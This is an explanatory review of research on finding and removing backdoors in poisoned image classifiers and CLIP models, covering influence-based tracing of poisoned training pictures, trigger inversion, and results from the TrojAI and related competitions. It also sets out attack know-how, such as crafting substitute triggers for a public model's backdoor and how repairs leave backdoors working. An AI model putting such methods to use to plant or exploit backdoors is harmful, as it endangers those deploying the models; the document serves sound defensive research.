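This estimate can mislead later in training. Once w₂ has reached 0.9, the gradient is only (0, −0.2) for both the poisoned dog and the new one, and their product is 0.04. Suppose the training set also contains an odd clean picture that the model gets badly wrong, with a gradient of (−3, −0.4). Its product with (0, −0.2) is 0.08, so it looks twice as influential as the poisoned dog.

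*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the low-loss penalty. It affects poisoned pictures because networks learn triggers so easily that the loss on those pictures soon becomes tiny. Dividing every gradient by its length corrects for this, because only the gradient's direction then counts. The poisoned dog then gets a score of 1, and the odd clean picture gets 0.13.

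The researchers first tried this on an artificial problem that should have been easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, which they could only have learned from those 150 pictures. Yet none of the four older methods tested consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential pictures, and one put frogs at the top. After renormalisation, all four methods ranked zeros in the top five.

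Hammoudeh and Lowd's best method, GAS, renormalises the gradients at several points during training and sums the results, so the owner needs saved copies of the model from those points. They used it to repair models by removing the most influential training images and retraining until the model classified the attacked image correctly.

In backdoored two-class CIFAR-10 models trained on 10,000 pictures, GAS removed about 131 of the 150 poisoned pictures (87.6%) and 49 of the clean ones (0.50%). Although the search started from a single triggered image, the overall attack success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. For a clean-label attack with 50 poisoned pictures among 25,000, GAS removed about 33 poisoned and 5 clean pictures, which was enough to correct the classification of the attacked image.

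Defenders can also look for the attacked image. The classification of most images depends weakly on many training pictures, so an image whose classification depends strongly on an unusual number of them is suspicious. For the clean-label attack, this test usually ranked the attacked image first among those checked.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect poisoned images to be harder to find when they make up a large part of the training set, such as 10%, because they no longer stand out. Most of the relabelling tests by Shan and colleagues use a 10% rate, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

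### Newer ways to trace a mistake

In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measure how each training picture's influence changes when they alter the misclassified image, for example by blurring or rotating it, and pair it with a random label. This breaks the link between the trigger and the target class, so the influence of the poisoned pictures falls every time, while the influence of clean pictures shows no clear trend. They flag a training picture if its influence falls sharply for nearly all the altered versions.

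The method was tested on BadNets, Witches' Brew and a faint pattern over the whole image, with 125 to 500 poisoned images out of 50,000. Retraining without the flagged images repaired the classifier better than five other detection methods did. Finding most of the poisoned images is important because, in earlier work cited in the paper, retraining without a random half of them didn't remove even a BadNets backdoor.

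One of the five was TRAK, a popular attribution method from 2023. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it treats the network as approximately linear, compresses the gradients at random, and averages the results from a few trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that TRAK can get the exact ranking wrong but reliably finds the most influential pictures. Li and colleagues found that it often misses poisoned ones. Both may be right, since a single poisoned picture out of 500 may have hardly any influence on its own.

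The storage required depends on how much of each gradient the owner keeps. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) used 20,480 numbers per picture for TRAK on CIFAR-10. The same setting on ImageNet would produce about 26 billion numbers for each trained model, or 105 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A company could manage that, but the total grows if TRAK averages over many models. A version that takes less computation may also be inaccurate. In *Traceprop* (2026), TRAK with five saved models took 691 seconds on two CIFAR-10 classes, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.029 with the real effects of removing data.

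*MAGIC* (2025) instead computes a gradient through the entire training process, and almost perfectly predicts how removing random training data changes one specific model. This takes about as much computation as retraining the model for each image investigated, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), so it could be practical for a single suspicious image. But the prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members. In the model with 75 poisoned dogs, that sum is 0.013, while removing them all would lower the score by 0.987. Good predictions for random removals therefore don't guarantee good predictions for a whole set of poisoned pictures, though the poisoned pictures might still rank highest.

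*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution on a backdoor attack. The attack relabelled 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and used a different small grid as the trigger for each class, so 50 of the 50,000 training pictures were responsible for each triggered test image. The paper's method, InfoLoss, found nearly all of them, while the influence methods it was compared with performed poorly. However, CIFAR-10 is a small dataset, and the 2022 experiments by Shan and colleagues on ImageNet and 2.6 million faces are closer to a realistic size.

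Once an expert has confirmed that a few pictures are poisoned, the owner can search for others like them. SAGE compares every training picture with a small set of confirmed poisoned and clean ones, using features from a network trained on other data. In tests on CIFAR-10 against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures for each attack and discarded less than 2% of the training set.

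### Searching without a misclassified image

An owner who hasn't seen the backdoor in action can still look for unusual training pictures. Cognitive Distillation, for instance, can rank the training pictures by the size of their masks. Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use the features in the last hidden layer, one class at a time. Both rely on the network representing poisoned pictures differently from clean pictures with the same label.

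The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the pictures furthest from the average in that direction. Suppose a class has eight clean pictures, four with features (1, 0) and four with (−1, 0), and two poisoned ones with features (0, 10). The average is (0, 2), and the features vary most along the second coordinate. The squared distance from the average along that coordinate is 64 for the poisoned pictures and 4 for the clean ones.

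If the trigger shifts the features by only 1, the poisoned pictures are at (0, 1). The features now vary most in the first direction, where the poisoned pictures score 0 and the clean ones score 1, so the method would flag the clean pictures first.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that its method often removed every poisoned picture, and that retrained models misclassified triggered images at most 1% more often than clean models did. Shan and colleagues measured the method's precision at 95.3% and its recall at 92.4% on BadNets in CIFAR-10, but only 43.2% and 67.4% on faces with real eyeglasses. It also failed in most of the hidden-trigger tests by Saha and colleagues, although they let it flag 135 pictures per test, more than were poisoned.

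Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned if the groups are distinct enough. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) argues that this should work because the network recognises a clean cat by its cat features, but recognises a poisoned dog labelled as a cat by its dog features and the trigger. The argument is weaker for clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned picture does show a cat.

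*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that activation clustering produces two groups even if nobody has poisoned the data, so the owner needs a way to tell a real split from a meaningless one. The survey adds that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 doesn't separate the features well enough. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on natural backdoors and found that sets of clean images often split as distinctly as sets that included triggered ones.

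### When the training data is out of reach

Poison Forensics and GAS need the training data, which many people who use a model never see. Someone who downloads a classifier can't run either method on it, even with the weights and a perfect example of the attack. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes the same problem for people who audit published language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses trusted images that the model has never seen (2,500 for CIFAR-10) to tell triggered images from clean ones. Without the training set, it can't identify a poisoned training image.

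In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their pictures, so nobody has all the training data in one place. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead traces a misclassified image to the participants responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that such methods typically require gradients stored during training.

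An owner who finds the poisoned pictures still needs records of where they came from to identify the attacker. *Traceprop* notes that existing attribution tools aren't connected to such records. Large collections of web images are a particular problem because they list addresses where the pictures can change. Han and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired web domains. An owner who saved only the addresses might later find a different picture there, or none.

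## Why does the search often return a different trigger from the planted one?

Someone who can't get the training data has to search the model for the trigger, and the pattern they find often activates the backdoor without looking much like the attacker's. SmoothInv's patterns had a higher attack success rate than the planted trigger on three of four models. The search can return a different pattern because many patterns have the same effect inside the network, because the model has weaknesses that nobody planted, or because the search was for the wrong kind of trigger.

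### Many patterns, the same features

Different patterns can produce the same features inside a network. Suppose one feature is the sum of two neighbouring pixels, b + c, which are both black in every clean picture. The attacker's trigger turns b white, which raises the feature from 0 to 1, and training makes the last layer output "target" when this happens. Turning c white instead, or turning both pixels mid-grey, also raises the feature to 1, so the last layer outputs "target" for all three patterns.

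A real network allows many more alternative triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that turn the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture into 512 features. For small changes such a network is roughly linear, so there are at least 2,560 independent ways to change the pixels that leave the features almost as they were. Adding one of these changes to the planted trigger gives a different pattern that should work about as well.

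They also measured how the planted trigger moves the features, by subtracting the average features of clean pictures from the average features of the same pictures with the trigger. The difference gives a direction d. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean pictures along d without changing the pixels. When the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, the average probability of the target class had risen from about 7% to about 90%. Any pattern that moves the features far enough in this direction should therefore work as a trigger, whatever it looks like.

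### What a second attacker can do

If many patterns work as triggers, someone who doesn't know the planted one may still be able to find another. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, tried this with only the model and some test pictures. They smoothed the model with noise and a denoiser, as SmoothInv later did, and altered pictures until the smoothed model misclassified them. The altered pictures often had conspicuous, dense spots of colour. A person then cropped a patch from one of these spots, or made a plain patch in the colour of one of its pixels, and pasted it onto other pictures.

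The table shows the ASR of these hand-made triggers, and of patches cropped at random from the altered pictures, on six ImageNet models.

| Attack | Classes | Planted trigger | Hand-made trigger | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 20.39% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 14.32% |
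| Clean-label patch | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 8.23% |
| Clean-label patch | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 18.02% |

The hand-made triggers had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the planted one every time, although at least one of these figures is for the best of several attempts. Some of them looked nothing like the original. In a model that distinguishes pandas from aeroplanes, a black and white trigger produced no coloured spots, because pandas are black and white too. Two noisy patches cropped from heavily altered pictures had ASRs of 88.60% and 83.00%, compared with 75.80% for the planted trigger.

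A patch can also fool a clean model, so the method needed a control. Sun and colleagues recruited 15 people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors. Five of them used the method on 50 models from the TrojAI competition and correctly identified whether a model was backdoored or clean 89% of the time. The triggers they made had an attack success rate of 97% on backdoored models and 6% on clean ones, so the patches must have relied on something the poisoning added.

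A second attacker could therefore download the same public model, make a patch that triggers its backdoor, and use the patch against anyone who has deployed the model. Blocking pictures with the first attacker's sticker wouldn't stop this attack. The second attacker needs the model's weights, or enough queries to estimate the gradients, and the method doesn't directly apply to triggers that are filters or warps.

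### Alternatives that survive a repair

Abad and colleagues searched specifically for patterns that use the same direction d as the planted trigger. For each picture x, they maximised

β · (h(x) · d) − ℓ(y_t, f(x))

where h(x) is the picture's features, ℓ is the loss for the target label y_t, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the features along d, and the second pushes the picture towards the target class. When each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, the patterns had an ASR of between 63% and 100% on 24 combinations of attack, dataset and network.

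They then repaired four CIFAR-10 models with each of two published methods, BAN and NAD, and searched again. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. In the Input-Aware attack, a second network generates a different trigger for each picture.

| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
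|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended pattern | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disabled the trigger but left the backdoor in place. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the search makes a new pattern for every picture, and such patterns may be ordinary adversarial perturbations. Even without d, a search for the target class succeeded 98.18% of the time on the BadNets model with changes of at most 8/255. Abad and colleagues don't report running either search on a clean model, so it's unclear how many of these patterns depend on the backdoor.

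A second attacker couldn't run the search as described either, because computing d requires the planted trigger. The hand-made patches are better evidence of a shared weakness, because a single patch works on many pictures and mostly fails on clean models. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a single pattern to future work.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A search can also find a natural backdoor, which may have nothing to do with an attack. The final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors started by the US intelligence agency IARPA, gives the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An attacker might exploit such a shortcut as they would a planted trigger.

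In one chapter, the researchers looked for natural weaknesses in clean models that classify pictures of places. They grouped the pictures by properties such as hour of day, cloud cover and map zone, and compared the model's performance inside and outside each group. They measured the difference as a z-score, in standard deviations of the random variation. For military facilities, the hour with the most extreme z-score was 8:00 to 9:00, at −14.3. The most extreme z-score for map zones was −15.5, in a group of five neighbouring zones where the model made fewer errors.

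The researchers tried 24 starting hours and 12 lengths, or 288 time windows, and kept the most extreme result. Across that many windows, chance alone would typically produce a z-score of about 3 or −3, so −14.3 is very unlikely to be an accident. But a z-score doesn't measure how large the difference is. A natural backdoor must send most pictures to one class, and a model can make more mistakes at a certain hour without doing that.

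*Isolate Trigger* provides more direct evidence by running the search on clean models for digits, traffic signs and faces. The patterns it found sent 81.42%, 73.66% and 90.48% of pictures, respectively, to a single class. Someone who saw only the 90.48% figure could easily conclude that an attacker had poisoned the face model. Retraining the models with these patterns and the correct labels lowered the rates to at most 0.26%, so a natural backdoor may be worth repairing even without an attack.

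### Telling a natural backdoor from a planted one

The most direct way to test whether a pattern depends on the poisoning is to try it on a clean model trained for the same task. In the two-pixel classifier from the start, s = 7a + 6b − 5, the weight of 6 came only from the poisoned pictures, so a clean version could be s = 7a − 5. In that clean model, turning pixel a white still gives every picture a score of at least 2, but turning pixel b white has no effect, so the first pattern is natural and the second depends on the poisoning.

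Results on real networks mostly support this test. The patches participants made in the 2020 study rarely worked on clean models. When Abad and colleagues tested clean models on pictures with the planted triggers, the triggers' success rate was close to chance, at about 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred.

The test can misclassify both natural and planted triggers, though. A natural weakness may exist in only one network, so a pattern that fails on a second network isn't necessarily planted. An attacker can also strengthen a weakness that the clean model already has. In the edited models that Eggen and colleagues studied, one trigger already worked before the edit, so the test would classify it as natural. The test also requires a clean model, or enough clean pictures to train one.

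Reese and colleagues suggest checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with stronger natural weaknesses. They would create a wide range of such models by deliberately strengthening accidental associations in the training data, such as the one between football pitches and schoolyards. They leave this to future work, so TrojAI does not establish how many false alarms natural backdoors cause.

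### Searching for the wrong kind of trigger

A search needs a description of what a trigger can look like, and it can miss any trigger that doesn't fit, as BEAGLE's patch search missed the warps. Even a method's settings can rule out the planted trigger.

*InverTune* searches CLIP models for a mask and a pattern that satisfy four conditions. The triggered picture should match the text for the target class, look similar to the clean picture, and have features fairly close to those of the clean picture, and the mask should be small. The researchers varied the weight of each condition and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the patterns they recovered. The table shows the results of making the penalty on mask size ten times as strong.

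| Planted trigger | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 83.73% | 43.32% |
| Patch optimised for CLIP (BadCLIP) | 89.72% | 20.83% |
| Blended pattern | 90.21% | 10.02% |
| Faint waves over the whole picture | 76.38% | 0.05% |

With the stronger penalty, the search still found a partly effective pattern for the BadNets patch but almost nothing for the waves. A defender who expected a small trigger might have chosen this setting and concluded that the model with the waves was clean.

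The search also needs a target class. CLIP can compare a picture with any text, so there is no fixed list of classes to try. InverTune computes one perturbation that disrupts the classification of all pictures, then picks the class whose share of the predictions rises most. In a model whose target was "mushroom", that class's share rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", which is also a mushroom.

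In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this step on two models with the target "banana". The first model's trigger was a small patch, and InverTune correctly identified "banana" as the target, with 76.34% of the predictions. For the second, they replaced the patch with a trigger covering the whole picture and left the other settings unchanged. The new trigger had an attack success rate of 93.77%, but InverTune identified "screen" as the target, with 72.95% of the predictions, and "banana" hardly appeared.

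According to Wang and colleagues, InverTune picked the wrong class because it uses a patch to identify the target. A patch can imitate the effect of another patch, but apparently not that of a trigger spread over the whole picture. The share of predictions didn't reveal the error, since it was nearly as high for the wrong class as for the right one. "Screen" may be a class that CLIP readily assigns to images containing a patch, in which case the search missed the planted backdoor and found a natural one.

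On 256 pictures, they also compared a faint change to the whole picture with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the middle. Both moved the picture's features as far as possible from their original values without aiming at any class. The table shows how much each change raised the probability of the planted target, and where the target ranked among 1,000 classes by the size of the increase.

| Planted trigger | Faint change to the whole picture | Patch in the middle |
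|---|---|---|
| Faint, over the whole picture (BadVision) | 30.61 points, 1st | 0.03 points, 218th |
| Patch in the corner (BadCLIP) | 0.11 points, 147th | 3.43 points, 1st |

The search had to use a patch, but the patch didn't need the right size or position, since the planted one was only 16 by 16 pixels. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's form should therefore run both searches.

That may still not be enough to identify the target. When Abad and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each picture in ordinary backdoored classifiers, without aiming at a class, the target was among the least common results. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of the pictures moved into the target class. A perturbation computed for one picture can push it into the nearest class, while one that has to work on every picture is more likely to use a shortcut such as the backdoor.

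### Does the recovered trigger have to match?

Researchers disagree about whether these differences matter. Abad and colleagues argue that detecting a backdoor takes only some pattern that activates it. *InverTune* likewise aims to activate the backdoor without physically reproducing the trigger. Neural Cleanse also repaired models well, although its patterns don't always resemble the planted ones. GARD, Wang and colleagues' repair method, doesn't recover a trigger. It repeatedly looks for patches and faint changes that disrupt the features, and retrains the model to ignore them. This lowered the ASR of the planted trigger to below 1% in all 12 tests, but it needed 20,000 clean pictures. With 1,000, the ASR for the BadVision trigger was still 87.59%.

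*Isolate Trigger*, by contrast, argues that attackers increasingly hide triggers among the features of the objects themselves, and that an inexact search will then recover those features instead of the trigger. For example, when Neural Cleanse searched a face model, it tended to produce a face rather than the trigger. A defender who repairs the model with that face may leave the real trigger working.

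The method in *Isolate Trigger* tries to avoid this by comparing the suspicious model f with a clean model f_s, trained on the defender's own pictures. It alters a picture x at one location to get x_i and computes

‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(x_i)‖

Suppose altering an eye changes the suspicious model's output by 0.9 and the clean model's by 0.8, while altering the trigger changes them by 0.5 and 0.1. The difference is 0.1 for the eye and 0.4 for the trigger. The search uses only locations where this difference lies between two thresholds, which should exclude most of the face.

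The table shows the average difference per pixel between the recovered and planted triggers, and how well the planted triggers still worked after the defenders retrained each model with its recovered trigger.

| Model and planted trigger | Pixel difference | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, several patches | 0.0026 | 0.04% |
| Digits, one patch | 0.0052 | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, one patch | 0.0224 | 0.13% |
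| Faces, coloured square | 0.0708 | 0.22% |
| Digits, waves over the whole picture | 0.2290 | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, waves over the whole picture | 0.2897 | 2.60% |

The six cases rank in the same order on both measures, so more of the backdoor survived when the recovered trigger was less accurate. But the two worst results are for wave patterns, which may be harder to remove for other reasons, and even then the ASR after repair was below 3%. A fairer test would use more and less accurate triggers to repair copies of the same model.

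A pattern can also work well without closely matching the planted trigger. On the face model with the coloured square, Neural Cleanse's trigger was about twice as far from the planted one as *Isolate Trigger*'s (0.153 compared with 0.071), but both caused a misclassification 99% of the time.

*InverTune* comes closer to a fair test, because it repairs models with the same six backdoors using two different patterns. One is the recovered trigger, and the other is the perturbation from the step that identifies the target class. After retraining with the recovered trigger, the planted triggers had an average ASR of 0.13%. After retraining with the perturbation, the average was 53.21%, even though such a perturbation can send nearly every picture to the target class. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher rates for two of the repairs with the recovered trigger, which would make that average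 0.34%.)

A high ASR therefore doesn't guarantee a good repair. The researchers had already found that perturbed pictures had quite different features from triggered ones, which may explain the poor result. If so, a recovered trigger needs to affect the network the same way as the planted one, but doesn't have to look like it.

Abad and colleagues had even less success when they retrained models on correctly labelled pictures altered with patterns from their own search. They then measured how well the same patterns and newly computed ones worked on each retrained model. The table gives the results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255.

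| Attack | Patterns used for retraining | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.70% | 97.24% |
| WaNet | 99.28% | 99.04% |
| Blended pattern | 95.73% | 95.13% |
| Input-Aware | 17.76% | 10.39% |

Except for Input-Aware, the retraining hardly helped, probably because the patterns differ from picture to picture, so the model has no single pattern to unlearn. Even for Input-Aware, new patterns reached 73.75% at a limit of 32/255. Abad and colleagues give no figures for the planted triggers after this retraining, so the table doesn't show whether the original attacker could still use the backdoor.

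In a separate experiment, they retrained models with the exact planted trigger. This lowered its ASR to near chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but patterns from their search often still worked. Retraining with a perfectly reconstructed trigger may therefore stop the original attacker but not one who searches for other patterns. *GARD*, *InverTune* and *Isolate Trigger* report only how well the planted trigger works after repair. To check whether other patterns still work, a defender would have to search the repaired model again, and run the same search on a clean model because some patterns might work on any network.

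## How well does trigger recovery do in independent tests?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on models they had poisoned themselves. In an independent test, someone else plants the backdoor and keeps the answer secret. Most of these tests measure only whether a method can identify the backdoored models, which it can do without recovering the planted trigger.

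### TrojAI's hidden models

IARPA's TrojAI programme ran such tests on a large scale. According to Reese and colleagues, its test teams trained 19,264 models for classifying images, detecting objects, processing text and other tasks. About half of the models had backdoors.

Each round usually had three sets of models. Teams developing scanners got the training set, with the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, kept the test set hidden on its own computers and ran the teams' software on it without an internet connection. Because a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, it might slowly tune its scanner to the test set, so NIST kept a third set to check for this.

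In the early image rounds, each picture showed an object, such as a traffic sign, pasted onto a street scene. The trigger was a coloured polygon or an Instagram-style filter, and one model could have up to four triggers. Some polygons worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To make a polygon work on only one class, the test team also put it on pictures of other classes and left their labels correct.

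The test team tried to train the models to resist adversarial perturbations, so that a pattern that fooled a model was more likely to have been planted. The August 2020 round did not use this training, and one of the teams found that natural backdoors caused many false alarms in that round. Most downloaded models haven't had this training either, so a scanner may raise more false alarms on them than on the TrojAI models that had it.

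Scanners returned a probability that each model had a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, a logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers. A scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. A scanner that gives a clean model a 0.99 chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model, so a few confident mistakes can make its average much worse. TrojAI later switched to AUROC, which doesn't penalize overconfidence in this way.

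The table shows the AUROC of three teams' trigger inversion methods in the image classification rounds.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

All three teams used trigger inversion, but their scores in February 2021 ranged from 0.61, not much better than guessing, to 0.93. The details of the search and of how a team judges its results evidently matter a great deal. Purdue's and SRI's scores that month were too close to show which was better, since the test set had only 288 models. In August 2020, Indiana's scanner ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time.

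These scores don't show whether the recovered triggers looked like the planted ones. One of SRI's methods, for example, computes several candidate triggers for each model, measures their shape, colour and success rate, and passes these measurements to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. The candidates can be poor copies of the real trigger, as long as they differ consistently from those found in clean models. The classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

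### Inversion compared with weight analysis

The other main approach in TrojAI was weight analysis, which examines only the weights, as DFBScanner does. One version treats every weight as a feature and fits a linear classifier to labelled models. The table compares the best of this version's seven variants with the best trigger inversion result in three rounds.

| Round | Linear weight analysis (AUROC) | Trigger inversion (AUROC) |
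|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Purdue's researchers point out that the August 2022 round used only two network designs and one dataset, which favours classifiers trained on other models. In the more varied February 2023 round, the linear classifier did little better than chance.

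Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially for the larger models in the later rounds. Weight analysis is much faster and works best on small models when similar models are available for comparison. This seems a fair summary of the whole programme, which included text models, but the evidence for image classifiers is less clear, because weight analysis easily won the September 2022 round.

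That round may have suited it because many of the later TrojAI models started from the same public weights, so a given weight had much the same role in each. In models trained from random starting weights, the order of the neurons is arbitrary. One solution is to sort the weights of each layer by size, so that (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3).

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tried this on models from another competition, with 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks. The method was trained on 90% of the models and tested on the rest. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs and from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits.

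### What limited the scanners

A scanner that did well in one round often did badly in another. The test team ran scanners from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other rounds. SRI's February 2021 scanners worked well on that round's models but not on older ones. None of the Purdue group's December 2020 scanners worked well on the February 2021 models, although its later scanners did better on models from older rounds. Scanners also tended to score higher on the public training models than on the hidden ones. They did about equally well on the test set and the third set, so the teams don't seem to have tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

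Computing time also limited scanners, which had ten minutes per model in one object detection round. Existing methods such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took 50 hours on average because they had to consider every combination of object, box and target class. Purdue's team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that makes a small change to the features. It can work poorly if several triggers lead to the same class, or if the trigger resembles something in ordinary pictures.

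Some object detection models responded only to a very precise trigger. The patterns Purdue's team recovered from these models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Adversarial patches can also work more than 50% of the time on clean models, so the success rate alone was not enough to tell poisoned models from clean ones.

### Removing the backdoor

In later rounds, TrojAI also tested how well teams could remove a backdoor. It scored them with a measure it calls "Fidelity", which has nothing to do with how closely a recovered trigger resembles the planted one:

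Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair lowers the ASR from 90% to 9% and the accuracy from 95% to 90%, the first part is 0.9 and the second is 0.95, so the score is 0.85.

On the image classifiers of June 2024, removing some weights scored 0.52 and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. SRI's best method scored 0.97 (another passage in the same chapter gives 0.94). It compares the features of each incoming picture with those of 300 reference pictures and corrects them if necessary. The planted triggers still worked on 7% of the pictures that contained them.

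This method doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so its score can't show whether better reconstruction leads to better repair. It also learned its corrections from 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that none of it is left.

### Marking where the trigger is

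A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 tested more than detection. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), who describe it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, organised it to study backdoors designed to be hard to detect. In one part, entrants received models they knew had backdoors and had to name the target class. In another, they had to mark the location and shape of the trigger patch. The organisers compared the answers with the true triggers, which they had withheld.

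The patches were random coloured noise, with a different size and position in each model. The organisers scored each answer by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the marked area and the real patch, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the patch is 5 by 5 pixels and an entrant marks a 5-by-5 square one pixel too far right and one too far down, the squares share 16 pixels and together cover 34, so the score is 0.47. Marking an entire 32-by-32 picture would score only 0.02 for the same patch.

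This is a strict test of position, but it doesn't measure the pattern, so a plain grey square in exactly the right place would get a perfect score. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper about a European Space Agency competition, makes the same distinction when it compares earlier contests. In the agency's own contest, entrants had to recover the trigger itself, but from models that forecast a series of measurements over time.

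The Trojan Detection Challenge's organisers also compared some existing detectors and reported the results in a notice to entrants, *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule*. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for a trigger, performed about as well as MNTD, which trains a classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models.

### Can people recognise the recovered trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether recovered triggers make sense to people. They planted 12 triggers in a single ImageNet classifier. Four were patches, such as a smiley or a strawberry, and four were styles, such as redrawing the picture with the texture of jaguar fur. The last four were objects, such as a fork or an apple, that already appeared in some training pictures, so the researchers changed only the labels of those pictures.

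Each patch or style trigger poisoned one in 3,000 training images, or about 430 in all, and each object trigger poisoned about twice as many. The attack success rate (ASR) was 92% to 98% for the patches, 82% to 100% for the styles and only 31% to 43% for the objects.

Nine tools then produced pictures of what might trigger each backdoor. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. TABOR, the only one of the nine designed to find backdoors, was among the worst, although the researchers had first reproduced its published results on small triggers. No tool helped people identify the style triggers.

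The researchers gave the tools the target class and, where it mattered, the source class, information that an investigator often lacks. But the questions required a picture that a person could recognise, and a search might return a speckled pattern that activates the backdoor perfectly but that no one can identify.

Three of the best tools came from Casper and his co-workers. Two adjust a network that generates natural-looking pictures until its patches make the classifier predict the target class. The third, SNAFUE, searches for real photographs whose features resemble those of such patches.

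Sun and Kolter argued that a generator would be unlikely to produce a trigger it had never seen. Their argument is convincing for a square of random noise, but a generator trained on photographs can draw something like a strawberry or a fork. So the benchmark probably favours these tools, and they might do badly on the noise patches from the 2022 competition.

Casper and colleagues also tried the easier problem of finding the trigger in a picture that contains it. They ran 16 tools that, like Grad-CAM, highlight the parts of a picture that matter to a classifier, and compared the highlighted areas with the true position of the patch. Most of the tools did little better, if at all, than a simple program that highlights edges, so such a map may not be reliable for cutting a trigger out of a suspicious picture.

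### Four secret triggers

The classifier also had four object triggers that the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition in which entrants knew the target classes and had to name the triggers, using any method. The table shows their guesses.

| Entry | Target: lawn mower | Target: drum | Target: coho salmon | Target: punching bag |
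|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
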